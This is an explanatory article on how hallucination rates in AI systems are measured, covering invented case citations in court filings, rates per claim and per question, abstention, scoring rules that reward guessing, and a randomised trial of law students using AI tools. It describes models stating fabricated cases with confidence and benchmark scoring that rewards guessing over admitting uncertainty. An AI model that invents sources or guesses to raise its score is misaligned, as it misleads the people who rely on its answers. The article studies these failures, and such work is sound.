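# Measuring hallucination rates in AI systems with randomised and controlled evaluations

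## What a hallucination is and what a controlled evaluation does

A hallucination is content that an AI system generates and presents as fact, although it is false or its source does not support it. The term mostly refers to the output of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models write by predicting likely continuations of a text, and a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. Researchers therefore measure a hallucination rate, the number of hallucinations divided by a stated total, such as the number of answers or citations. A controlled evaluation measures this rate under conditions that the researcher sets in advance. Researchers compare these conditions, called arms, such as lawyers with and without a chatbot, or the same model with and without a search engine.

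### Truth and support

The best-known hallucinations are invented court cases. They are fabricated references, which are citations to a case, paper, page or web address that does not exist. In June 2023 P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm over a brief in Mata v. Avianca, an injury claim against an airline. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the French legal researcher Damien Charlotin, records that the brief cited at least six decisions that no court had issued. ChatGPT had invented the decisions and the quotations from them. One was Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, supposedly decided by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Castel attached its text to his opinion as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases,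 at first included that text, with links to other invented cases.

A citation can also fail when the case is real. In *Hallucination-Free?*, an evaluation of legal research software, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) use the example of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. It does, under Obergefell v. Hodges. An answer that says so but cites Miranda v. Arizona, which concerns the rights of suspects in police custody, is misgrounded because the case has nothing to do with the claim. They count misgrounded claims as hallucinations, along with false statements. They class the same correct answer without a citation as incomplete, since it asserts nothing false.

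Factuality is whether a claim is true, while source faithfulness is whether the given source supports it. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and reports. They point out that a true statement can still fail as an answer from a particular document if the document does not contain it. In Ayinde v Haringey, a 2025 London housing case, for example, the claimant's lawyers cited five cases that did not exist, apparently generated by an AI tool. The judge called one of the legal points "wholly logical, reasonable and fair in law", but the case cited for it was fake (quoted in Prospect, *The use of artificial intelligence in courts*, 2025).

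Conversely, an answer can be faithful to its source but wrong about the law. Magesh and colleagues describe an answer about abortion law that relied on a real opinion, still in force, which set out the standard from Planned Parenthood v. Casey. The Supreme Court had overruled Casey in 2022.

Sellers and officials do not all use the word in this sense. LexisNexis has advertised "hallucination-free" citations, which is accurate insofar as the links lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool that cited Brown v. Board of Education in reply to every question would pass that test. In *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, the barrister Matthew Lee quotes a much broader definition from official guidance for UK judges, "incorrect or misleading results that AI models generate", which covers errors of every sort. Two published rates can therefore differ widely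 just because they use different definitions.

Some claims are neither supported nor shown to be false. When the task is to answer from a supplied document, an answer fails if it makes a claim that the document doesn't contain. In an open task, a claim may still be true even if a checker can't find a source for it, and Yu and colleagues would mark it as unknown.

None of these failures shows by itself an intent to deceive. Charlotin gave a simpler explanation in an interview published in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), saying that legal citations all follow the same format, so a model can easily fill in the template with a case that does not exist. Yu and colleagues require evidence of goal-directed concealment or strategic misrepresentation before they call a statement deception. To get that evidence, a researcher has to test whether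 the statement changes when the incentives change, and whether the system had access to the correct information. A false answer is not enough, even if the model repeats it or later contradicts it.

Much the same is true of the people who file the documents. Lee lists misunderstanding of the tools, poor supervision and pressure to produce something authoritative as causes, and places deliberate attempts to mislead only at the serious end. Castel did find bad faith in Mata, but he stressed the lawyers' later conduct. After their opponents and the court challenged them, the lawyers stood by the cases and submitted copies that ChatGPT had also made up.

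### Retrieval and reasoning

Retrieval grounding, which engineers also call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), means giving a model documents or search results on which to base its answer. A search system first picks out documents that seem relevant to the question, and the model then receives them with the question and writes its answer. Without retrieval, a model asked for the year of a court case has only what it learned in training, which may be enough for a famous case such as Brown v. Board of Education but not for an obscure one. Retrieval can fail at either step. Most search systems rank documents by similarity of text, so a passage that closely matches the question's wording may come from another state or from before the law changed. The model may also misread a good document or follow its training instead.

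A reasoning mode is a setting in which the model generates intermediate reasoning before it answers, often with a budget that the user can raise or lower. Some providers display this text, while others show a summary or nothing. Yu and colleagues use "reasoning model" more broadly, to include systems that sample several lines of reasoning or call on tools, and models trained specifically for multi-step problems. A researcher can test a mode by switching it on and off in one model, but testing the effect of special training means comparing different models. Displayed reasoning is also generated text, so it may contain hallucinations, and it need not reflect how the model reached its answer (Yu and colleagues call this separate property process faithfulness).

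### Four kinds of evidence

In a randomised trial of people using AI tools, researchers assign participants at random to work with or without the tool, on tasks such as legal drafting. Random assignment spreads skill, experience and diligence across the groups, so if the trial is large enough, a clear difference in errors comes from access to the tool. The trial measures errors in the finished work, after participants have caught some hallucinations and missed others. A law firm deciding what to buy needs this measure, but it is an indirect measure of the model because careful users can hide a high hallucination rate. The result also depends on who takes part, since students may check the output more or less than partners do.

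A matched comparison changes one factor and keeps the model, the questions, the other settings and the grader the same. The grader is the person, AI model or procedure that decides whether an output contains a hallucination. Such a comparison supports a narrow causal claim, that the changed factor raised or lowered this model's hallucination rate on these questions. A close match is hard to achieve. Yu and colleagues mention a comparison of two modes of Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in which the model and the test items were the same but the prompts and the rules for selecting each next word differed. For comparisons of training methods, they ask that both versions start from a common base model and that the developers hold the other training choices constant, which few outsiders can arrange.

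Many published comparisons test complete products. Magesh and colleagues put the same legal questions to three commercial research tools and to OpenAI's GPT-4 without retrieval. One of the tools, Lexis+ AI, draws on a full library of cases and statutes, according to its maker, while another, Ask Practical Law AI, searches only a collection of practical guides. The products also differ in their search systems and filters, and the companies publish little about any of this. Such a test can show which product gave fewer hallucinated answers to those questions at that date, but not why. If a tool with retrieval does better than a model without it, retrieval is a plausible reason, but so is any other difference between them.

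The remaining kind of evidence is a count of incidents in use. The researcher assigns nothing and only collects cases in which a hallucination was discovered. Such a count shows that a type of failure occurs outside the laboratory, and it preserves detail about how the failure happened and its consequences. It does not give a rate, as the record of court filings shows.

### What the court filings can and cannot tell

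By November 2026, Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide involving hallucinated material in legal filings (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He finds them through referrals and targeted searches, and generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. The UNC Law Library reports that in early June 2026 his database held 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had attached its warning about unverifiable citations to 889 decisions and Westlaw to 797. In the UK, Lee's tracker reached 100 entries in October, but he includes suspected and disputed cases and warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). The Canadian total depends on whether citations or decisions are counted. National Magazine (2026) counts 249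 fictitious citations in 138 decisions from January 2024 to mid-April 2026, and in 102 of those decisions the court found or presumed that AI was the cause.

These figures are all numerators. Calculating a rate also requires the number of filings that lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, which nobody has. A LexBlog post promoting the legal software of the company Clio instead compared some 955 American cases with the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, and arrived at a rate of one in 41,000. The post acknowledges that the 40 million figure includes all the filings prepared without AI.

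The AI-assisted share has proved difficult to measure directly. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detection program flagged between 10% and 98% of the same set of 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. If those shares held nationally, which is only an assumption, Clio's figure would range from one in about 4,100 AI-assisted cases to one in about 40,000.

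The same gap affects comparisons between groups. An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society covered 114 American cases involving lawyers. Solo practices and small firms made up 90% of the firms, and half of the cases that named a tool involved ChatGPT. If lawyers do half of their AI drafting with ChatGPT, we would expect it to account for half of those cases with only an average error rate.

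The numerator is incomplete as well. An invented case enters the record only if an opponent or a judge looks it up, the court writes about it, and a collector then finds the decision. Charlotin's coverage is best for the United States because American court records are easier to obtain. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports a breakdown by the firm LawDistrict of 3,609 recorded errors: 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented a real case and 20% were false quotations. These figures probably overstate the share of invented citations, because a clerk can discover in minutes that a case does not exist, while someone has to read the opinion to notice a misrepresentation.

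Trends in case counts are not a reliable guide to hallucination rates either. The American count rose from 37 cases in 2024 to 524 in 2025, according to figures in Langham (2026), but Charlotin began his database in April 2025, and the press attention that followed gave courts and opponents more reason to look for errors. His quarterly counts fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in the fourth quarter by 23 November. He attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools. He may well be right, but the counts would also fall if lawyers checked more carefully, or if errors shifted from invented cases to subtler mistakes that courts miss.

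### Confounds

The jump in 2025 thus combines a possible rise in bad filings with a rise in the number of people searching for them. The increase in searching is a confound, meaning a factor that differs between the things compared and could itself produce the observed difference. Controlled evaluations are designed to remove confounds, two of which cause most of the problems in this field.

Grader effort is the time a grader spends searching and reading before deciding whether an answer contains a hallucination. Suppose that a tool produces 100 citations, of which 5 are to cases that do not exist and 15 are to real cases that do not support the claim. A grader who only looks up the names will report 5 hallucinations, and one who reads the opinions will report 20. If the first grader checks one product and the second checks another, identical products will appear to differ by a factor of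 four. This can happen unintentionally, because a product that links every citation is easier to check than one that prints only case names, which the grader has to search for. Assigning participants at random does not prevent this, because the grading comes afterwards. The researcher has to use the same checking procedure for all arms and, where possible, hide from the graders which arm an answer came from.

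Two equally accurate tools can appear to have different error rates if one is given harder questions. Suppose each tool errs on 2% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones. If the first gets 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones, its expected error rate is 5.6%. If the second gets 20 easy questions and 80 hard ones, its expected rate is 16.4%. This kind of imbalance arises in ordinary use because people have more reason to turn to a specialised tool or a long reasoning mode when a problem is hard. Giving every arm the same questions removes the imbalance, but if the questions are so easy that both tools answer nearly all of them correctly, the evaluation will not show a real difference between them.

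## Units, denominators and unanswered questions

Two researchers can give a system the same questions, agree on every hallucination in its answers and still publish different rates. One may divide the number of hallucinated claims by the number of claims in the answers, while the other divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions. Both rates would be correct, but one could be several times the other.

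### Six rates from one set of answers

Suppose a system receives 100 questions. It answers 50 correctly and 30 incorrectly, and abstains from the other 20 by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Six of the correct answers include a false detail, so 36 responses contain at least one hallucination. In total, the responses make 400 claims, of which 48 are hallucinations, and give 160 citations, of which 24 are fabricated or misgrounded.

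In the formulas below, c is the number of questions the system answers correctly, p is the number it answers only partly correctly, i is the number it answers incorrectly, and a is the number of abstentions. In this example, p is zero.

| Rate | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Per claim | hallucinated claims / all claims | 48/400 = 12% |
| Per citation | failed citations / all citations | 24/160 = 15% |
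| Per question asked | i / (c + p + i + a) | 30/100 = 30% |
| Per response | responses with at least one hallucination / all responses | 36/100 = 36% |
| Per question attempted | i / (c + p + i) | 30/80 = 37.5% |
| Per question not answered correctly | i / (p + i + a) | 30/50 = 60% |

The useful rate depends on the decision. An editor who will check a report line by line can use the rate per claim to estimate the number of corrections. A patient who will act on an answer as a whole needs the rate per response. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer they already have needs the rate per question attempted, because the questions the system declined are no longer relevant.

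The rate per claim also depends on how the grader divides up the text. A grader could count "The Supreme Court decided Obergefell in 2014 by five votes to four" as one claim, or as three claims about the court, the year and the vote. Only the year is wrong (it was 2015), so the error rate is 100% with one claim and 33% with three. A system can improve its rate per citation by citing sources only for its safest claims, and a system that cites nothing has no such rate.

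OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the model, applies two of these units to the same answers. On prompts typical of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of the model, had a 65% lower share of claims containing an error than its predecessor o3, and a 78% lower share of responses with at least one major error. Only the first figure includes minor errors, so the difference between the two reflects severity as well as the unit.

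The difference is much larger between short-answer questions and long-form writing. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking had a hallucination rate of 40% on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. On FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people, its error rate without web access was 3.7% of claims, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. This is partly because a SimpleQA question asks for one particular fact, while a model writing a biography chooses which facts to state. If it doesn't know the person's birthday, it can leave it out, and the omission isn't recorded as an abstention.

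### Longer answers

If every sentence has the same chance, r, of containing a hallucination, an answer of n sentences will have r × n sentences with hallucinations on average, so longer answers will have more of them. If the errors are also independent of one another, the chance that an answer contains at least one is 1 − (1 − r)^n.

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of such summaries. The lowest rate comes from Asgari and colleagues (2025), who counted hallucinations per sentence. If each sentence independently has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, a 25-sentence note has a 31% chance of containing at least one, and a 50-sentence note has a 52% chance.

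The estimate assumes that hallucinations occur independently, which puts it close to the highest possible value. At this rate, a 25-sentence note has 0.37 hallucinated sentences on average, so at most 37% of notes can contain a hallucination, and that happens only if no note has more than one. But a model that gets a drug name wrong might repeat it in the history, the medication list and the plan. If hallucinations always came in threes like this, only about 12% of notes would contain any. To find the true share, researchers have to count the notes that contain hallucinations as well as the hallucinated sentences.

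When two systems write different amounts, the difference in length can bias a comparison in either direction. The rate per response makes the more thorough system look worse. If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and errors are independent, 14% of 10-sentence notes will contain at least one, against 52% of 50-sentence notes, although any given sentence is equally reliable. Padding lowers the rate per claim. A note with one false claim out of 25 has a rate of 4%, and adding 25 correct claims about the patient's name and appointment reduces it to 2% without removing the false one. Researchers can limit the problem by asking for answers of similar length, or by reporting both rates along with the average number of claims.

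### A denominator that changes with the model

The highest rate in the table is calculated per question not answered correctly. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis publishes it for its test of factual knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model answers without documents or a search engine, and is told to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

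Jackson and colleagues chose their denominator to measure how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one, which is a reasonable measure of overconfidence. But the denominator consists of the questions the model did not answer correctly, so it differs between models that take the same test.

The results of two leading models of 2026 show how much this matters. In October Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with v1.1, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. A site that collects benchmark results lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 61.6% correct on this version, with a hallucination rate of 49.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 68.4% correct, with a hallucination rate of 70%. Multiplying a model's hallucination rate by the share of questions it did not answer correctly gives the share of all questions it answered incorrectly,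 which for Astra is 0.498 × 38.4%, or 19.1%.

| Share of questions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61.6% | 68.4% |
| Incorrect | 19.1% | 22.1% |
| Partly correct or not attempted | 19.3% | 9.5% |
| Incorrect, of those not answered correctly | 49.8% | 70% |
| Incorrect, of those answered correctly or incorrectly | 23.7% | 24.4% |

The 20-point gap in the hallucination rate shrinks to 3 points when we divide wrong answers by all the questions, and to less than one point when we divide them by the answers that were clearly right or wrong. More than half of the 20-point gap comes from Fable's smaller denominator. If Fable had given the same number of wrong answers but missed as many questions as Astra, its hallucination rate would have been 58%.

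The Fable figures agree with Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which reports 68% correct and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, which for Fable is 68.4 minus 22.1, or 46.3. The Astra figures are less certain because the company's written summary lists only the top three models on each measure, and Astra is not among them. But they are close to the 51% that Artificial Analysis (2026) announced for Astra in September, on the older questions.

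With this denominator, a model can appear to get worse when it improves. The system in the first example had 50 correct answers, 30 wrong ones and 20 abstentions, giving a hallucination rate of 60%. Suppose it learns the answers to 10 of the questions it abstained on. It now has 60 correct answers, the same 30 wrong ones and 10 abstentions, and its rate has risen to 75%.

A model can also have a low hallucination rate when most of its answers are wrong. In the 2025 test, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% but answered only 16% of the questions correctly. This means it answered about 22% incorrectly, so a clear answer from Haiku was more likely to be wrong than right. Claude 4.1 Opus, which had the highest net score at the time, was right on 36% and wrong on about 31%. Its hallucination rate works out at 49%, nearly double Haiku's, but its answers were more likely to be correct.

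### Equal knowledge, different abstention

Astra and Fable differ in both knowledge and willingness to answer. Two smaller OpenAI models from 2025 come closer to isolating the effect of willingness. On SimpleQA without web access, OpenAI reported that o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 75%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and had a rate of 26%. OpenAI did not specify the denominator in the system card, but the two percentages add up to 100% or less for all seven models in the comparison, which is consistent with both being shares of all the questions. If they are, o4-mini abstained on about 1% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 52%.

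The two models apparently knew about the same amount. For every 100 questions, o4-mini attempted some 51 more than its successor and got only 2 more right. A ranking by accuracy would have put it first for doing so. By any of the three rates per question it was far worse, but the size of the difference again depends on the denominator:

| Wrong answers as a share of | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
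|---|---|---|
| All questions | 75% | 26% |
| Questions attempted | 76% | 54% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |

The middle row qualifies the other two by showing that gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong in more than half of the answers it gave, even though it often declined to answer.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that developers have been encouraging models to behave like o4-mini. (Three of the four authors were at OpenAI.) Their argument begins with pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains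 no errors.

Later training could teach the model to admit that it does not know. But Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this, because they award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a probability q of being right, guessing earns it q points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is better whenever q is above zero. A model that picks a birthday at random will be right about once in 365 attempts, and on such a benchmark it will beat an equally knowledgeable model that abstains. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scale may still place an abstention below a passable answer that contains hallucinations.

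The mathematics is simple and hard to dispute, but it only establishes the best strategy for getting a high score. How far benchmarks have shaped any particular model's behaviour is an empirical question. The contrast between o4-mini and its successor at least shows that a developer can release a model that abstains much more often with little loss of accuracy.

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers. The examiner chooses a confidence threshold t and tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The average score from answering is then

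q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. With a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, and with 90% it is 9 points. With 75% it is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). Some human exams have used penalties of this kind, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 on SimpleQA and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4. On these results, o4-mini scores higher only if the penalty is below about 0.04 points, which means treating a wrong answer as less than about a twenty-fifth as bad as a correct answer is good.

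Kalai and colleagues also want the threshold to appear in the instructions. Otherwise the model isn't told how confident it should be before answering, and no single policy is best for every penalty. The net score on AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1 point, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. But as Jackson and colleagues describe it, the instruction only tells the model to answer if it is confident. Two models with the same knowledge could get different scores because one answers at 40% confidence and the other only at 90%.

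A penalty of this kind works best for questions with one short answer. A biography with ten false statements is worse than a biography with one, but both count as wrong if any false statement makes the response an error. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and also that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" are too few categories. For example, a model that cannot give the exact date of someone's birthday might reasonably reply that it is in the autumn.

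### Lowering the rate by refusing

The usual objection to hallucination rates is that a system can lower its rate by refusing to answer. A system that refused everything would have a rate of zero on AA-Omniscience, and some models have come close to that rate. On the older version of the test, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis recorded was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. On v1.1 the lowest rate is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The third-highest net score is 46 and Argon is not in the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

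A model can have a low hallucination rate and still answer many questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11% and the highest net score, 54, so it must have answered about 59% of the questions correctly and fewer than 5% incorrectly. Artificial Analysis also reported that Astra's hallucination rate on the older version was 51%, compared with 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

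Penalties for wrong answers do not fully meet the objection either, because abstaining still carries no penalty. In the 2025 test, a system that refused every question would have had a net score of 0, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this would have placed it fourth of the 36 models. They reply that this is rare in practice, since the model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions and the next attempted 65%. The leading scores have since risen, so a score of 0 now looks much worse by comparison.

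The problem recurs in Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index, which combines its tests and replaces the net score with two components. Accuracy has a weight of 10%, and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. A system that refused every question would earn 5 of the 15 available points, while one that answered everything and got 40% right would earn 4. The formula also ranks Astra above Fable, with 8.7 points to 8.3 on the figures above, although Fable has the higher net score.

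The simplest safeguard is to publish the shares of questions answered correctly, partly correctly, incorrectly and not at all, so that readers can calculate any of the rates per question. Readers still cannot tell from these shares whether a system abstained from questions it could have answered. To find out, a researcher can repeat the test with different thresholds, as Kalai and colleagues suggest, including a threshold of zero, at which the model should give its best guess however unsure it is. The model was too cautious if it then gets most of the previously unanswered questions right, but it was right to abstain if nearly all of those guesses are wrong.

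## Randomly assigning people to AI tools

A randomised trial measures the errors left in the work that people hand in, whereas the rates in the previous section describe text straight from a model.

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) ran a trial of this kind with law students in October 2024 and reported it in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2026. The students worked without AI, with Vincent AI, or with o1-preview. Vincent is vLex's legal research assistant and uses retrieval. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, and the students used it without retrieval. The researchers found 3 hallucinations in the work done with Vincent, 11 with o1-preview and 4 without AI.

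vLex announced the result in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) under a headline saying that Vincent hallucinated even less than humans. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) presents the trial as further evidence that a tool's architecture matters, meaning whether it uses retrieval. Both readings rest on 18 hallucinations in about 760 documents.

### Six assignments in rotation

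The researchers recruited 127 participants from more than 250 upper-level students at the Minnesota and Michigan law schools, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. They gave each student six assignments like those law firms give first- and second-year lawyers: an email to a client, a memo for a partner, a nondisclosure agreement, a motion to consolidate, a persuasive letter about whether a covenant not to compete was enforceable, and a written analysis of a complaint. At least one of the researchers and a practising lawyer developed the assignments.

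A computer sorted the students at random into three groups, and the group determined which tool a student could use for each assignment. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), gives the rotation:

| Assignment | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI | o1-preview | Vincent |
| 2 | Vincent | No AI | o1-preview |
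| 3 | o1-preview | Vincent | No AI |
| 4 | No AI | o1-preview | Vincent |
| 5 | Vincent | No AI | o1-preview |
| 6 | o1-preview | Vincent | No AI |

Each row contains all three conditions, so a difficult assignment affects every arm equally. Each column contains every condition twice, so the same people work in all three arms. Balancing the columns is particularly useful when errors are rare. Suppose one student pastes in whatever a chatbot writes. If each student used a single tool for all six assignments, this student could put six bad documents into one arm, but the rotation limits that number to two.

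Before the experiment, the researchers trained the students to use the AI models. Graders later scored each document from 1 to 7 for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism. The registry entry describes the graders as law professors, while Law360 calls them lawyers. They weren't told which tool the student had used, but they may sometimes have guessed from the polish of the writing or the lack of typos. In a separate review in the paper, quoted by vLex, reviewers who knew which tool had been used found that work done with AI was generally more polished and largely free of typos.

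None of the five scores counts hallucinations. A low accuracy score could reflect an invented case, a missed exception or a wrong date. The registry entry does not define a hallucination or give a procedure for finding one, and Law360 describes the term only as made-up facts. The choice of procedure could affect the comparison, because a database lookup exposes invented cases but not misquoted or misrepresented ones, as CITP Blog's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* points out.

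Some of the hallucinations with o1-preview were easy to detect. Johnston quotes the researchers in *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)* as saying that the model occasionally produced "entirely fabricated" cases. Vincent retrieves real opinions, so errors made with it are more likely to be misreadings, and reviewers who only looked up citations would have missed more of them.

### Three against eleven

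If all 127 students completed all six assignments, each arm contains 254 documents. If no document had more than one hallucination, hallucinations appeared in 1.2% of documents written with Vincent, 1.6% of those written without AI and 4.3% of those written with o1-preview.

These percentages depend on which assignments the denominator includes. A nondisclosure agreement rarely cites cases, so a model has little opportunity to invent one. If all the hallucinations were in the memo, the motion and the letter, the denominator would be about 127 documents per arm, and the rates would be 2.4% with Vincent and 8.7% with o1-preview. The ratio between the tools would stay the same, because the rotation gives every arm the same mix of assignments.

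The next question is how easily chance could produce a split of 3 to 11. The usual tests for comparing two percentages rely on an approximation that is poor when the counts are this small. An exact test works out the probabilities directly. If the two tools were equally prone to hallucination, and students used them for equal numbers of documents, each of the 14 hallucinations would be equally likely to turn up in either arm, like a coin landing heads or tails. There are 2^14, or 16,384, possible sequences of 14 tosses. The number of sequences with three heads or fewer is

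1 + 14 + 91 + 364 = 470.

The chance of a split at least this favourable to Vincent is therefore 470/16,384, or 2.9%. Since a split equally favourable to o1-preview would have been just as surprising, the two-sided p-value is twice that, about 0.057. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

The table shows the results of the same test for each pair of arms. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates, which is roughly the range of ratios that fit the data.

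| Comparison | Counts | Observed ratio | Two-sided p | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview to Vincent | 11 to 3 | 3.7 | 0.057 | 0.97 to 20 |
| o1-preview to no AI | 11 to 4 | 2.8 | 0.12 | 0.8 to 12 |
| Vincent to no AI | 3 to 4 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.1 to 4.4 |

An exact test of whether all three arms share one rate also happens to give a p-value of about 0.057.

The first row is moderate evidence that students handed in more hallucinations with o1-preview than with Vincent. The p-value is just above 0.05, which does not show that the tools were equal. The best single estimate is that the rate was between three and four times as high with o1-preview, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 20.

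The claim that Vincent did better than unaided students has no statistical support, because the seven hallucinations split 4 to 3, which is as even as seven can be. The researchers were more careful than vLex. The first version of the abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering* said that students produced roughly the same number of hallucinations with Vincent as without AI. In the journal version, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) write that Vincent "avoids introducing more hallucinations". This is a stronger claim because it rules out an increase, whereas the working paper's counts are compatible with a rate more than four times that of unaided students.

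The calculation also assumes that hallucinations occur independently, but they can cluster in a few documents, as in the medical notes discussed earlier. If the 11 hallucinations with o1-preview had come from only five documents, and the 3 with Vincent from three, comparing the number of documents would give a p-value of about 0.73. The total number of hallucinations is a poor basis for a test unless the researchers also report how many documents and students the hallucinations came from.

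Repeated work by the same student is a lesser problem. A student who is careless with every tool will tend to make errors in all three conditions, and these largely cancel out when the conditions are compared. But if a student trusts o1-preview in particular, both of that student's o1-preview documents may contain hallucinations, and the effective sample is smaller than 254. An analysis can allow for this by treating the student as the unit and comparing each student's work across the conditions.

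### How large a trial has to be

Researchers can estimate the necessary size before they recruit anyone. Suppose that the true rates are 1% with one tool and 4% with another. The number of documents needed in each arm is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.04 × 0.96] / (0.04 − 0.01)² ≈ 420.

The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance threshold of 5%, and 0.84 to a power of 80%. Power is the chance that the trial will detect a difference of the stated size if one exists. Each student in this rotation contributes two documents to each arm, so the trial would need 210 students. An exact test is more conservative and would need about 490 documents per arm. With 254 documents per arm, the power is just under 60% even by the simpler formula.

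Power falls quickly as the difference narrows:

| True rates | Documents needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 17% and 33% | 110 |
| 5% and 20% | 70 |
| 1% and 4% | 420 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |

The first row uses the lowest and highest hallucination rates that Magesh and colleagues found in the unedited answers of commercial legal research tools. Differences between unedited answers are easier to detect because hallucinations are more common before anyone has corrected them. The more carefully participants check their work, the larger the trial has to be.

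Small trials also tend to exaggerate the differences they detect. With 3 hallucinations in one arm, the other needs at least 12 for the exact test to give a p-value below 0.05. If the true ratio were two to one, a trial with counts this low could reach significance only if chance raised the observed ratio to about four to one, which would then be the published result.

Showing that a tool does no harm is harder still. Suppose that unaided students put hallucinations in 1.5% of their documents, and a law firm wants evidence that a tool raises that rate by no more than one percentage point. If the tool has no effect on the rate, a trial needs about 1,800 documents per arm, or about 900 students in the same rotation, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a larger increase with a one-sided test at the 5% level. Even an arm with no hallucinations in 254 documents would be compatible with a rate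 as high as 1.2%.

### Registration after the trial

Registering a trial means publishing its design and the outcomes it will measure, ideally before collecting any data. This makes it harder for researchers to measure many outcomes and report only the ones that turned out well. If a trial compares two identical treatments on 20 independent outcomes, on average one outcome will show a difference with a p-value below 0.05.

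Schwarcz and colleagues registered their trial on 20 December 2024, more than six weeks after it ended on 4 November. The entry fixed a list of outcomes before the working paper came out the following March, but it does not rule out choices made after the researchers had seen data. The primary outcomes are the quality scores, the time students reported spending on each assignment, and productivity, defined as quality divided by time. The entry does not list hallucinations as an outcome. By contrast, Magesh and colleagues registered their test of legal research tools in advance, with hallucination as a central outcome.

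Hallucinations are an obvious thing to count in a study of AI in legal work, so the researchers are unlikely to have found this outcome by searching through dozens. The definition of a hallucination is a more realistic concern. Someone has to decide whether a wrong page number is a hallucination or a slip, and whether an invented case cited three times counts once or three times. With totals this small, one decision can change the result. The p-value would have been 0.09 if reviewers had dismissed one of the 11 hallucinations as a typing error, and 0.035 if they had found a twelfth. A definition fixed in advance, and applied by reviewers who do not know which condition the work came from, would remove most of this freedom.

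The trial's funding raises less concern. Two law firms, Fredrikson & Byron and Robins Kaplan, and the two law schools paid for it. OpenAI and vLex gave the students free access to their products but provided no money, according to the 2026 article's funding statement. Both companies had an interest in the result, but providing free access gave them no obvious way to influence it.

### Dropouts, compliance and spillover

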